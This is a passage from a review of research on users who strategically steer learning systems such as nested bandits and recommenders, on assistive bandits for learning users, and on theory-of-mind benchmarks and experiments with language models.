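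Approximating the belief with a single peak is reasonable for the passive model and for one-step steering, because a logistic likelihood combined with a normal starting belief always produces one peak. The mixture can produce two, because a yes to "wood" might come from a person who has "violin" in mind and is steering, or from one who has "plank" in mind and is rating. The approximation describes the belief around one peak and can miss the other, so the system may stop considering an explanation that is still quite likely.

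**Virtual arms** matter only for longer plans. If the person looks four questions ahead and there are 100 words, an exact calculation must cover 100⁴, or 100 million, sequences of questions for each first answer. Peltola and colleagues replace all the possible next words with one virtual arm, an imaginary word whose features are the average of theirs, weighted by how likely the inner bandit is to ask about each. Then only the person's three later answers create branches, so there are 2³ = 8 sequences for each first answer.

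The calculation is exact for a bandit that picks its questions without randomness, because there is only one possible next word to average. It is least convincing when the likely next words are far apart. In the row of ten items, if the next question is equally likely to be about either peak, the virtual arm has half of each peak's feature. No item in the row has that combination of features, so the modelled person plans her answer to a question the bandit cannot ask.

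Peltola and colleagues mostly use one-step planning, partly because they do not expect people to predict a system's behaviour far ahead. They also keep the outer bandit simple. It infers the person's preferences from her answers and applies Thompson sampling to this improved belief, without planning ahead around her behaviour. *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (2024) describes a system that does plan around its user. The user and the system take turns choosing one coordinate each of a point on an unknown function, and the system simulates the user's likely choice before making its own. The system scored better than one that planned without a user model, but it took about a minute to compute each action, too slow for a live session.

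### The person's picture of the system

The model assumes that she predicts the inner bandit correctly, which would be hard for a new user. She would have to know which words the bandit treats as similar, how uncertain it is at the start and how it picks questions. In the simulations, the features come from Word2Vec, a program that learned from a large collection of news text to represent words as lists of numbers. If she expects a yes to "wood" to lead to musical instruments, but those numbers place the word near forests and fuel, her yes will not steer the inner bandit toward instruments. The outer bandit then interprets her yes as if she had known exactly what effect it would have, and draws the wrong conclusion about her.

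*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) makes this gap explicit in its model of recommender system users. These users plan around what they believe the algorithm to be, regardless of how the platform actually generates recommendations. In the word game, the inner layer should therefore be the system the person imagines, even if no engineer would build it. Peltola and colleagues suggest an extension for a person who is uncertain about the bandit, for example about how it chooses its questions. Her planning problem would then include a belief about the bandit that she revises as she watches it, which would make the problem harder to solve.

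Katt and Kaski build the difference into their general model. They describe a user by what she wants, what she thinks the AI believes, and how she values changes in that belief. The probability that she gives a particular piece of feedback grows exponentially with how much she would value the belief she expects the AI to form from it. When the task is to find the highest point of a function, they assume that she wants the AI's best guess to be close to the true maximum, whereas the person in Peltola and colleagues' bandit model wants the next questions to be about relevant words. The extra freedom in Katt and Kaski's model makes inference computationally demanding, and they list as an open question how to assign starting probabilities to the beliefs she might think the AI has.

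Even a person who understands the inner bandit perfectly is wrong about which system she is using. One NeurIPS reviewer objected to this part of the design. Because the person and the machine have the same goal, the reviewer expected a joint model with an equilibrium in which each side's strategy suits the other's. Without such a model, the reviewer saw no clear reason why the combination should work.

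In the ten-item example, the mismatch does no harm. If the person discovers that the outer bandit interprets her answers as steering, she still has no reason to change her yes about the sixth item. The outer bandit infers from it that she wanted to go towards the higher peak, and moves that way. Another layer would therefore add nothing. That will not hold for every arrangement of arms, and Peltola and colleagues give no theorem about when it does.

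## The bandit case: tests, and whether people steer as the model assumes

There is no theorem about when the nested bandit helps, so the case for it depends on experiments. Peltola and colleagues tested it on simulated people who steer exactly as the model assumes. They also tested it on ten real people, who may not have steered at all.

### Simulated people

The simulations of the word game use a stock of 10,000 words. In each of 100 repetitions, the program draws 100 words from this stock as arms and makes one of them the target, and the game lasts 30 questions. Relevance is 0.98 for the target, 0.5 for a word whose similarity to the target is 0.5, and 0.02 for an unrelated word.

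Some simulated people, whom Peltola and colleagues call naive teachers, rate each word, saying yes with a probability equal to its relevance. Others, called planning teachers, steer by looking one question ahead, with β = 20. Each kind plays with a system that has a passive user model, one with an active user model and one with the mixture of the two. The main score is the total relevance of the words the system asks about. A second score measures how often the system puts a random pair of words in the right order.

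| | Passive system | Active system | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who rates | baseline | much worse than baseline | about the same as baseline |
| Person who steers | better than baseline | much better than baseline | about as good as the active system |

A person who steers a passive system does better than one who gives honest ratings, although Peltola and colleagues called this gain small in 2018 and marked in 2019. The larger gain comes when the system also models the person as steering. One likely reason is that honest ratings often carry little information. If the system assigns a yes a probability of only 2 per cent, the answer carries about 0.14 bits on average. A steering answer depends on where the person wants to steer the system, so it can carry close to a full bit. This would also explain why steering helped most when few of the words were relevant.

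The active system does badly with people who rate because it treats their chance answers as strong evidence, as it did in the example with two independent arms. A few such answers can lead it far from the right word. As in Milli and Dragan's proof for assistance games, assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't is worse than the reverse.

The mixture draws weaker conclusions from each answer and learns over time whether the person is steering. In the simulations, this removed nearly all of the damage, and people who steered did only slightly worse with the mixture.

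Planning further ahead improved the results again, especially at three or four questions. In these tests the simulated person and the system's model of her planned the same number of questions ahead, so the gain is available only with people who plan that far. The gain also depended on how reliably they chose the better answer. People who steered did worse when the researchers lowered β to 10 or 5 for both the person and the model.

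The pattern held with 500 words instead of 100, and with two other sets of items, white wines and plant leaves. Peltola and colleagues also tried steering a different kind of learner, which sorts points into two classes and requests labels for the points it classifies with the least certainty. Without steering, it kept requesting labels for unhelpful points. A teacher who gave a few false labels steered it to more representative ones, and its accuracy improved over ten requests.

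These simulations are close to a best case for the nested model, because the people who steer predict the inner bandit perfectly and the active system has the right β for them. They show that the method works if people behave as it assumes, and that the mixture is safe if people only rate. They don't cover people who steer based on a wrong idea of the system.

### Ten people and twenty words

The ten participants in the user study were university students and researchers. Each played twenty rounds with a passive system and twenty with the mixture, in random order, without knowing which was which. Each of the twenty words on the list was the target once per system. A round lasted fifteen questions. Participants got a cinema ticket for taking part and could earn a second by helping the system find the target quickly.

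The mixture had the higher average score, and the difference was statistically significant after twelve questions (p < 0.01). This is encouraging for such a small study, since every participant used both systems. But the task was much easier than the simulated one. With twenty words and fifteen questions, a system that asked about a new word each time would reach the target in three rounds out of four.

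The study doesn't show that anyone planned. It compares a system that allows for steering with one that does not, and the first may have done better for some other reason. Peltola and colleagues say they cannot convincingly attribute the improvement to participants having a useful picture of the system.

The researchers do have one piece of evidence that people were not just rating relevance. Before the game, participants scored how relevant every word was to every other, from 0 to 100. When the researchers generated answers from these scores, the results were worse than with the participants' live answers, so people seem to have answered differently once they were playing. But some of that difference may come from turning the scores into yes or no answers.

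People may also have been playing something like the children's game of hot and cold, saying yes whenever a word was closer to the target than the last one. A player who does this judges each word against the previous one rather than on its own, but she does not predict the next question. Her answers would still look a lot like steering, because they indicate a direction. The mixture might therefore work well with her even though its explanation of her behaviour is wrong.

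To make the sequence of questions less random, the researchers replaced Thompson sampling in the outer bandit with UCB, which picks the word with the highest optimistic estimate. They describe changing only the outermost rule, so the person in the model presumably still planned around a bandit that used Thompson sampling. If so, a participant who had worked out exactly how the real system chose its questions would not have matched the model.

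A better test would compare the mixture with a third system that allows for hot-and-cold answers but has no inner bandit. Halfway through, the test could also change how the system picks its questions without changing the wording. People who steer should adjust their answers once they notice the change, while people who rate or play hot and cold should not.

### Do people steer recommenders?

The music-player experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* came closer to that kind of test, because it varied what people believed about the system. The researchers analysed data from 657 people who listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart each song.

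The experiment had two parts:

- **What the answers were for.** The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population.
- **What the algorithm looked at.** Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. The rest got no such information.

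The songs were random for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people believed.

People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it tracked their listening time. Those who expected recommendations used the buttons on 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if trying to get through more of them while the algorithm was learning.

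People may have pressed "like" more often because the instructions had just mentioned it. The researchers answer that people who heard only about listening time used the buttons less than people who heard nothing, although their instructions did not mention the buttons. That is a fair point, but those people may have been thinking about something else. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain this way, because the instructions gave no hint about which buttons to press.

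One result fits steering less well. If people use what they know about an algorithm to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter more to people who expect recommendations. The researchers looked for this difference and did not find it. They suggest that people brought ideas about algorithms from services like Spotify and relied on those ideas when they had something to gain.

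Even if we accept all of the effects, they support a weaker claim than the nested bandit assumes. A person who presses "like" more often may like every one of those songs, and may be giving more honest ratings because she thinks the system will use them. The person who says yes to "wood", however, gives an answer that is false as a rating. The experiment could not detect such answers because nobody knew which songs participants really liked. Because the songs were random, participants also had no chance to practise, so the experiment measured their willingness to influence an algorithm but not their skill at it.

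The survey afterwards is better evidence of false answers. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Like saying yes to "wood", the thumbs-up was a false answer meant to steer what the algorithm offered next.

Others did things the nested bandit doesn't model. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts, so the system got no evidence. One described clicking "like" on things they disliked, and vice versa, to stop YouTube from learning their preferences. The active user model would be badly wrong about that person, because it assumes the user wants the next item to be good.

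About 47 per cent of participants reported steering on the platforms they use, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as steering had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have reminded people of times they had done it.

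Other researchers expect less of this from users. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) write that they expect content creators to be somewhat strategic, "unlike users". They say this in passing while discussing creators, but it is a reasonable guess, because a creator's income can depend on the algorithm, while a listener gains very little from any one click.

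The two views are fairly easy to reconcile because they concern different quantities. Someone who once liked a bad song to support the band counts towards the 47 per cent. But the nested bandit's α is the share of a person's answers that are steering, and her α might be close to zero. Many people could therefore steer occasionally even if steering accounts for few clicks overall. The share is probably higher in the word game than on a music service, because players have a single goal, know that the system is trying to find it, and answer only a few questions.

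### What steering does to the data

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, three of the researchers behind the music experiment, had earlier modeled how steering affects a platform. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a platform commits to an algorithm, and a user who knows the algorithm then chooses how to behave. If the user's and platform's interests are close enough and the algorithm stays the same, steering can help the platform by providing cues it would otherwise miss. The simulated gain from steering a passive bandit is an example.

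When the platform changes its algorithm, people's old answers no longer predict what they will do, because they chose those answers to suit the old algorithm. Cen and colleagues show that giving the platform a wider range of user models, which would normally help, can even make it worse off. A designer who wants to replace a passive bandit with a nested one should therefore be careful about fitting the new model to old records.

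Switching to a signal that people are not yet steering may not help for long. If people choose their likes strategically and a platform measures how quickly they scroll instead, they may learn to scroll strategically too. Cen and colleagues doubt that platforms can correct the data afterwards, because people steer for so many reasons. They would rather remove those reasons, for example by letting people choose between several algorithms or give feedback directly.

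The nested bandit is an attempt at the correction they doubt. It is more likely to work in the word game than on a large platform, because a person playing the word game has only one plausible reason to steer.

### How much foresight steering takes

Steering is a greater burden when the platform's goals differ from the user's. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead the user must look in that case for steering to be worthwhile. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and once she starts playing them she keeps going for a long time. The platform earns more from long sessions, so it prefers to recommend the singer.

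She can change this by refusing the singer's songs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 9. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time and calm songs from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives to each recommendation relative to the one before it. Accepting the singer every time is worth 9/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so she should refuse only if γ is above 0.9.

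Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she cares about. If r(b) is the value of what she really wants and r(a) is the value of the tempting alternative, she should steer only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / [r(b) − r(a)]

Here the horizon has to be longer than 10. If the singer's songs were worth only 5 to her, the horizon would have to be longer than 2. A person with a shorter horizon gives in, and the platform in effect trains her. The condition applies when people with her tastes are rare enough for the platform to start with the singer. If they were more common, the platform would offer calm music from the beginning.

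This mainly requires her to be patient. The plan is just to refuse and wait, so she doesn't have to work through ten moves in her head. But Shirali assumes that the user knows how the platform will react and that the platform already knows how people like her behave. A real user would have to learn how it reacts by refusing songs, without being sure that refusing was doing any good.

A small button for showing disinterest lets her steer the platform while giving up less. Suppose that pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5 and that calm music holds her attention for half as long as the singer does. Her best plan is now to press the button and still play the song with a probability of just under one half. If she played it more often, the platform would still earn more from the singer and would have no reason to change. The necessary horizon falls from 10 to 6 because she no longer has to give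 up the song entirely.

In the word game, the person and the system want the same thing, so a false yes does her little harm and a short horizon is enough. The button would still be useful there. If the person could answer "no, but you're getting warmer", she could report both that "wood" is irrelevant and that its direction is right. The system would then have much less need to guess which of the two she meant. This seems a simpler remedy than a nested model wherever a designer can change the interface.

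### People who are still learning what they like

In the word game, the researchers tell the person her target. Someone choosing music or arranging a desk may still be finding out what she likes, and her early choices are then partly experiments. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how to help such a person. In each round:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the rewards she has seen.
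2. The machine sees her suggestion and pulls that arm or another one.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and what reward came out. The machine does not see the reward.

If the person already knew what she liked, the machine could pull the arm she suggests most often and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasted. If she is still learning, this strategy can fail permanently. For example, if she always suggests the arm with the best results so far, an unlucky start can put her off the better of two arms. She then keeps suggesting the worse one, the machine keeps pulling it, and neither gets the evidence that would change her mind. A machine designed to account for her learning can try the other arm for her.

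A worse learner can be easier to help than a better one. A person who plays "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the same arm again after a reward and switches at random after a failure. On her own she plays badly, because she abandons even an arm that rewards her nine times out of ten at its first failure. But a machine that chooses the arms for her can tell from her suggestions exactly when an arm gave a reward, since she repeats the last arm if it did and switches if it did not. The machine can then ignore her advice, keep its own record of the rewards and use the best bandit rule available.

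Someone who uses Thompson sampling plays better, but the machine learns little from any one of her suggestions. Each suggestion depends on everything she has seen and on a random draw, so she may switch after a reward or stay after a failure.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and also tried a network that wrongly assumed the person already knew the best arm and only made occasional mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

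| How the person chooses | Machine models her correctly | Machine assumes she knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Optimistic estimates with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the win-stay, lose-shift player fell only 3.5 points short of what she would have earned by always pulling the best arm. The best unassisted player, who used the Gittins index, fell 3.2 points short. The small loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since the machine could have matched the unassisted result by following the player's suggestions.

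Across the learning rules that Chan and colleagues tried, the assisted team did better when the person's first few choices revealed more about the best arm. The correlation between that information and the team's losses was −0.82. But the advantage of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the machine being able to override the person's choices. The rule helped less in versions of the game where those choices always took effect, because the person then bore the loss from every uninformative switch.

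A wrong model of how a person learns can also do harm. The machine trained for people who follow win-stay, lose-shift reduced the reward of people who mostly picked the arm that had done best so far. The machine trained for this second group helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. A designer who doesn't know how users learn might start with that machine, although no real people took part in these tests.

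None of these simulated people steers the machine or thinks about it, but they show how a nested bandit might misread a real user. A user might say yes to jazz on Monday and no on Friday because she has discovered she doesn't enjoy it. The mixture can model her answers only as steering or rating, and both assume her tastes were the same all week. It would probably treat her as an inconsistent rater and keep giving weight to Monday's answer.

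### People who forget

The nested bandit also assumes that the person remembers every question and answer. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), which shares an author, Kaski, with the nested bandit work, drops that assumption in a different task. A simulated person looks at an object in one room of a small maze, then has to walk to whichever of two exits has the matching object. At each step, she may forget any of the times she saw the object, with a probability that differs from person to person. She acts sensibly on whatever she still remembers.

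Her behaviour looks odd only to someone who assumes she has a perfect memory. When the probability of forgetting is 0.4, she looks at the object several times before setting off. At 0.7, she sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At 1, she picks an exit at random without looking.

The machine estimates how forgetful she is by considering a range of forgetting probabilities. For each one, it keeps a sample of what she might currently remember, much like the nested particle filter for interactive POMDPs. When she moves, it gives more weight to the probabilities that made the move likely. For example, if she turns back halfway, a good memory becomes less likely. Two levels of forgetfulness can produce the same moves for a while, and in one run the machine was undecided between 0.4 and 0.6 before it settled on the right value.

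An assistant can use the estimate to choose how to help. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that could remind a person of what she had seen, for a small penalty, or tell her where to go, for a larger one. It rarely intervened when people had good memories, gave moderately forgetful people more reminders and directions, and relied more on directions for people who would forget a reminder at once.

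The same idea could matter for steering. A person who has forgotten one of her early answers will misjudge what the bandit believes, and will choose her next answer to suit a state the system isn't in. The nested bandit would treat that answer as a deliberate choice made with full knowledge of the session. Katt and Kaski's general model can represent such mistakes because it allows the person to be wrong about what the AI believes, but it takes much more computation.

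It would also take more data. In the maze, the error in the estimate of forgetfulness fell by 90 per cent after 45 steps, and the machine already had the layout, the person's goal and a model of how her memory fails. In the word game, it would have to use fifteen answers to learn how much she forgets, whether she is steering and which word she has in mind.

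## Machines that track what people believe about them

The nested bandit misinterprets a person who misunderstands how it works. A system could instead consider several misunderstandings she might have and infer from her behaviour which one fits. It could also give her information that corrects the misunderstanding. Callaghan and colleagues built a learner that does both and tested it with people in their card-sorting task.

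### A learner that looks for its teacher's mistakes

Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, and each feature has three possible values. Each rule assigns a different value of one feature to each of two bins. Under one rule, for example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. There are 24 such rules. The teacher knows the rule and places one card at a time, and after each card the learner displays a short statement about what it believes. The teacher tries to end the lesson when she thinks the learner is certain of the rule, but the lesson continues if it isn't.

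The green cards make the rule harder to teach. Suppose the teacher puts only red cards in bin 1 and only blue cards in bin 2. Those placements would also be correct if bin 1 were for green and bin 2 for blue, with red allowed in either, or if bin 1 were for red and bin 2 for green, with blue allowed in either. To rule out both alternatives, she has to put a green card in each bin, even though green is not part of the rule.

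People might overlook this because of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. A red card resembles the rule, so a teacher may overestimate how much the learner infers from it. Confirmation bias may also lead her to expect the learner's statements to be about the rule she is teaching, which distorts what she infers from them. Callaghan and colleagues model both biases by giving extra weight to similarity.

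The learner keeps a belief over interactive states, each of which combines a rule with a model of the teacher. Each model of her includes what she thinks the learner believes, and the models differ in how much similarity sways her. After each card, the learner goes through these steps:

1. It updates its belief about the rule.
2. For each model of the teacher, it works out what she would now think it believes.
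3. It gives more weight to the models that predicted the card she placed.
4. It compares its real belief with the one she probably attributes to it, and chooses what to display.

The learner updates its beliefs as in an interactive POMDP, but it never solves the POMDP, which would take the most computation. It picks each statement with a fixed scoring rule and doesn't plan how that statement might affect the lesson ten cards later.

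Normally the learner displays one statement about a part of the rule that it would gain a lot from settling, such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." It adds a second kind of statement when it detects that the teacher is mistaken about what it believes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the learner gives a probability of 0.4 to the rule being about shape, but is sure the teacher thinks it gives 0.9. The score is the gap of 0.5 multiplied by both probabilities, or 0.18. If the score is above a threshold, the learner displays that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule is about shape, but that another feature, such as fill, is still possible.

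### Thirty teachers

Callaghan and colleagues analysed lessons by 30 people, after excluding three who had misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three learners, one of which was the second-order learner. The other two had no model of the teacher, but to keep the comparison fair they sometimes displayed two statements about their own uncertainty. One did so whenever the second-order model would have, and the other did so at random moments.

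The main measure was how informative each card was, compared with the best card the teacher could have placed at that point. After two statements, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others (p < 0.003 for both). One of the others had the same timing, so the content of the statements must have helped. After a single statement, both learners with the second-order timing did better than the one with random timing, and did not differ significantly from each other.

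People also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. Other benefits were small or absent. Teachers tended to use fewer cards and make fewer premature attempts to end the lesson, but these overall differences were only marginally significant (p < 0.09 and p < 0.10). With so many measures, a few such results could occur by chance. The lessons took no less time, and teachers were no more confident that the learner was learning or that they understood what it knew. Many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

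So people taught better without noticing, in a task that most could manage anyway. A simpler design might do as well here, since a learner with only 24 possible rules could list those it had not yet ruled out. Callaghan and colleagues limited each statement to one part of the rule so that the teacher would have something to work out. In a task with thousands of possibilities, the full list would be too long to be useful, and choosing which uncertainty to mention would matter more.

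*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) goes further and argues that good collaboration does not require a machine with a theory of mind. It cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the important thing was to improve people's understanding of the agent. The card-sorting learner falls between the two positions because it models the person's beliefs to improve her understanding.

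### Answering questions about nested beliefs

Callaghan and colleagues had to write down every rule and every bias in advance. A language model can discuss other people's beliefs without such a list, and researchers have mostly tested this ability by asking questions about stories. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended these tests from second-order questions to fourth-order ones.

In one of their stories, five people are in a workshop with a pear. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, and Charlotte and Benjamin leave after her. Aiden then moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, moves it to a red treasure chest. Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is? If we ignore what the characters tell each other afterwards, the answer is the blue suitcase, because both Isabella and Aiden were there when Benjamin left.

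GPT-4, the best model He and colleagues tried, answered about 59 per cent of all questions correctly. They also used a stricter score, which counted a correct answer only if the model had also got all the easier questions about the same story right. On that score, accuracy fell from almost perfect on questions about the pear's real location to almost zero on questions about fourth-order beliefs.

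Newer models do much better. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step, correctly answered 78 per cent of a sample of the same questions and 71 per cent of the fourth-order ones. Gemini 3 Flash got 92 per cent overall and 84 per cent at fourth order. With a method called RecToM, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5 both got 100 per cent.

RecToM turns the story into a list of events and the state of the world after each one. For the question about the pear, it keeps only what Isabella could observe, then what Aiden could observe within Isabella's version, then what Benjamin could observe within Aiden's. A character who misses an event keeps their earlier belief. The last version ends with the pear in the suitcase, so RecToM answers "the suitcase". Each extra layer needs one more pass through the list, as in the logic that van de Pol and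 colleagues studied.

### Does counting beliefs measure depth?

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores like these overstate what models can do, because a question can mention four beliefs without requiring anyone to keep four beliefs apart. The paper proposes a measure called effective order. To calculate it, we take the names in a question one at a time, starting from the outside, and at each step find the latest event that settles the belief so far. The effective order is the number of different events found. Three third-order questions about the pear story can each have a different effective order.

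| Whose beliefs, from the outside in | Events that settle them | Effective order |
|---|---|---|
| Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin | Emma's move settles all three | 1 |
| Isabella, Charlotte, Benjamin | Isabella's move, then Emma's for the other two | 2 |
| Isabella, Aiden, Benjamin | Isabella's move, Aiden's move, Emma's move | 3 |

In the first row, everyone saw the same thing and none of the people named saw anything later, so a reader can ignore the nesting. You et al. found that of the 120 fourth-order questions in HI-TOM, which are its hardest, only three had an effective order of four and 89 had an effective order of one or two. In 85 per cent of them, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

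They then wrote a new benchmark, HopToM, whose main questions have full effective order, and tested four language models on it without extended thinking. Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | First order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
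| Average of four models | 73.5 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

When You and colleagues examined two smaller open models, they found that many wrong answers would have been correct for a shallower question. On fourth-order questions, such answers made up 75 per cent of one model's errors and half of the other's. Hiding the paragraph that supported the shallower answer usually affected those answers most, so the models seem to have stopped partway along the chain of beliefs.

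The case against the old benchmark is convincing, so RecToM's 100 per cent is weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning. The low scores on the new benchmark are harder to interpret. With extended thinking, the four models averaged about 60 per cent at fourth order and 58 per cent at fifth, but the question format can change scores considerably. Across main and control questions together, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34 to 92 per cent when it could choose from seven options instead of answering openly, while GPT-6 Sol hardly changed. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but a 58-point jump suggests the open questions also measured something besides depth.

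The human scores raise a similar doubt. People could not reread the stories and answered only 58 per cent of even the first-order questions correctly, so memory must explain part of their failure. But at fourth order they scored 42 per cent on control questions that allowed shortcuts and only 7 per cent on questions that did not, which is some reason to distrust the older finding that adults reliably follow four orders of belief in a story.

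The best reply to You and colleagues is that effective order measures only the depth that arises when people have seen different things. In the word game, the person and the system see the same questions and answers. Their beliefs differ because they interpret an answer differently, and the person who says yes to "wood" has to work out how the system will interpret her answer. A count of events would miss this, as well as the levels in the beauty contest, where everyone has seen the same things. You and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out uncertainty and beliefs inferred from indirect cues, and that it does not establish how much reasoning someone did. In the pear story, a reader can get even the third question right just by asking where Benjamin thinks the pear is.

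Effective order is a good check on tests about who saw what. When a machine has to model what someone believes about it, neither count is very informative, and looking at how the machine uses its beliefs is more useful.

### From answers to actions

Raising a model's scores on theory-of-mind tests does not necessarily improve its interactions with people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested in conversations four techniques that raise these scores, such as prompting the model to take the other person's perspective. The techniques produced no statistically significant improvement in mathematics, coding or document editing with simulated users. They slightly improved GPT-4o's replies in simulated counselling. A hundred people compared replies in conversations about problems such as academic pressure, and the gains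 were often too small for them to notice. The study used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are old models, so its results are better evidence about the techniques than about what current models can do.

Negotiation is a better test of how agents use their beliefs, because a negotiator who misjudges the other side gets a worse deal. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents negotiated over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each agent had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both agents wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed.

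The agents were polite and reached a deal in 96 per cent of 160 negotiations, but 76.6 per cent of those deals missed the best outcome on the shared issue. Deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have missed it about 75 per cent of the time. The agents left 20.5 per cent of the available points unclaimed, slightly less than the 24.1 per cent for random deals.

Li and colleagues then used the finished transcripts to ask about each side's beliefs. An agent correctly named its partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When asked what the partner believed the agent's own top priority to be, it matched the partner's stated belief 72.5 per cent of the time. An agent that assumed its priorities were obvious would have matched only 51.2 per cent of the time, because that is how often the partner's belief was correct. So in at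 least 21 per cent of cases, the agent correctly predicted a mistaken belief.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation well but are poor at tracking the mind behind it. The 72.5 per cent figure is hard to interpret, however, because a single language model answered all the questions for both sides. It read the same transcript when it predicted the partner's belief and when it later answered as the partner, so a good deal of agreement would be expected even if it had no insight into anyone's mind. A person or a different model might have drawn other conclusions from the same conversation.

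The conclusion also conflates inferring what a partner believes about an agent's priorities with inferring what the partner wants. The partner's belief depends mostly on what the agent has said and offered, so the conversation is the right place to look for it. The nested bandit likewise infers the inner bandit's belief from the questions and answers. The agents did badly at inferring what the partner wanted, which is a first-order problem that adding higher orders of belief would not solve.

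One reason the models did badly is that they relied on their own preferences. Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a reader with its own points table and varied only the table. The reader identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when the table matched the negotiator's preferences, but 51.6 per cent of the time when it was reversed. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed the result by only about 5 percentage points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference. A model may therefore seem to understand a person well only because the test gave both similar goals.

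The agents also had to report their beliefs in words, and these reports may not match whatever drives their choices. A survey by Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers read a character's beliefs from a language model's internal activity and changed the model's answers by altering that activity.

Researchers can avoid both difficulties by using games in which they set the opponent's reasoning depth and judge a model by its moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) has people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms fixed at level 0, 1 or 2, much as Buergi and colleagues did with people. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests separately whether a model can use a known depth and whether it can discover the depth itself.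 In one condition the prompt describes how the opponent reasons, and in the other the model can only look up the opponent's past choices.

### What people expect of an AI opponent

A machine that models what a person believes about it needs information about what people tend to assume. In strategic games, people often assume that an AI system reasons more deeply than another person would. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person version of the beauty contest. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who picked 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

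Of the eleven students who picked 0 against the language models, six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would tie and share the prize. Both groups were wrong, because the two models, which are now very old, had each picked 50. The students still won, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who pick 50. The same mistake could have hurt their results in a game where the best reply depends more closely on the opponent's choice.

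The difference may be partly due to practice, because everyone played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the human version of this game came before all the other games, the gap between the averages shrank to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The number of zeros still rose by about as much as before.

A much bigger experiment separated what people hear about an opponent from how it plays. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid in pairs, or against an AI agent, for a prize of 100 points. Both bidders pay their final bid but only the higher bidder wins, so the lower bidder has a reason to keep raising. A person who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by raising to 105 and winning. The opponent then faces the same choice.

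Everything the participants read about their opponent was true, though often incomplete. Some read that they would face a human, some that they would face an AI "trained to play optimally", and some that it could be either. Others read only that they had "an opponent". Because the same kind of opponent appeared under several descriptions, Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effect of the words alone:

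- Mentioning a human as a possible opponent raised the typical final price by 6.7 points.
- Mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points.
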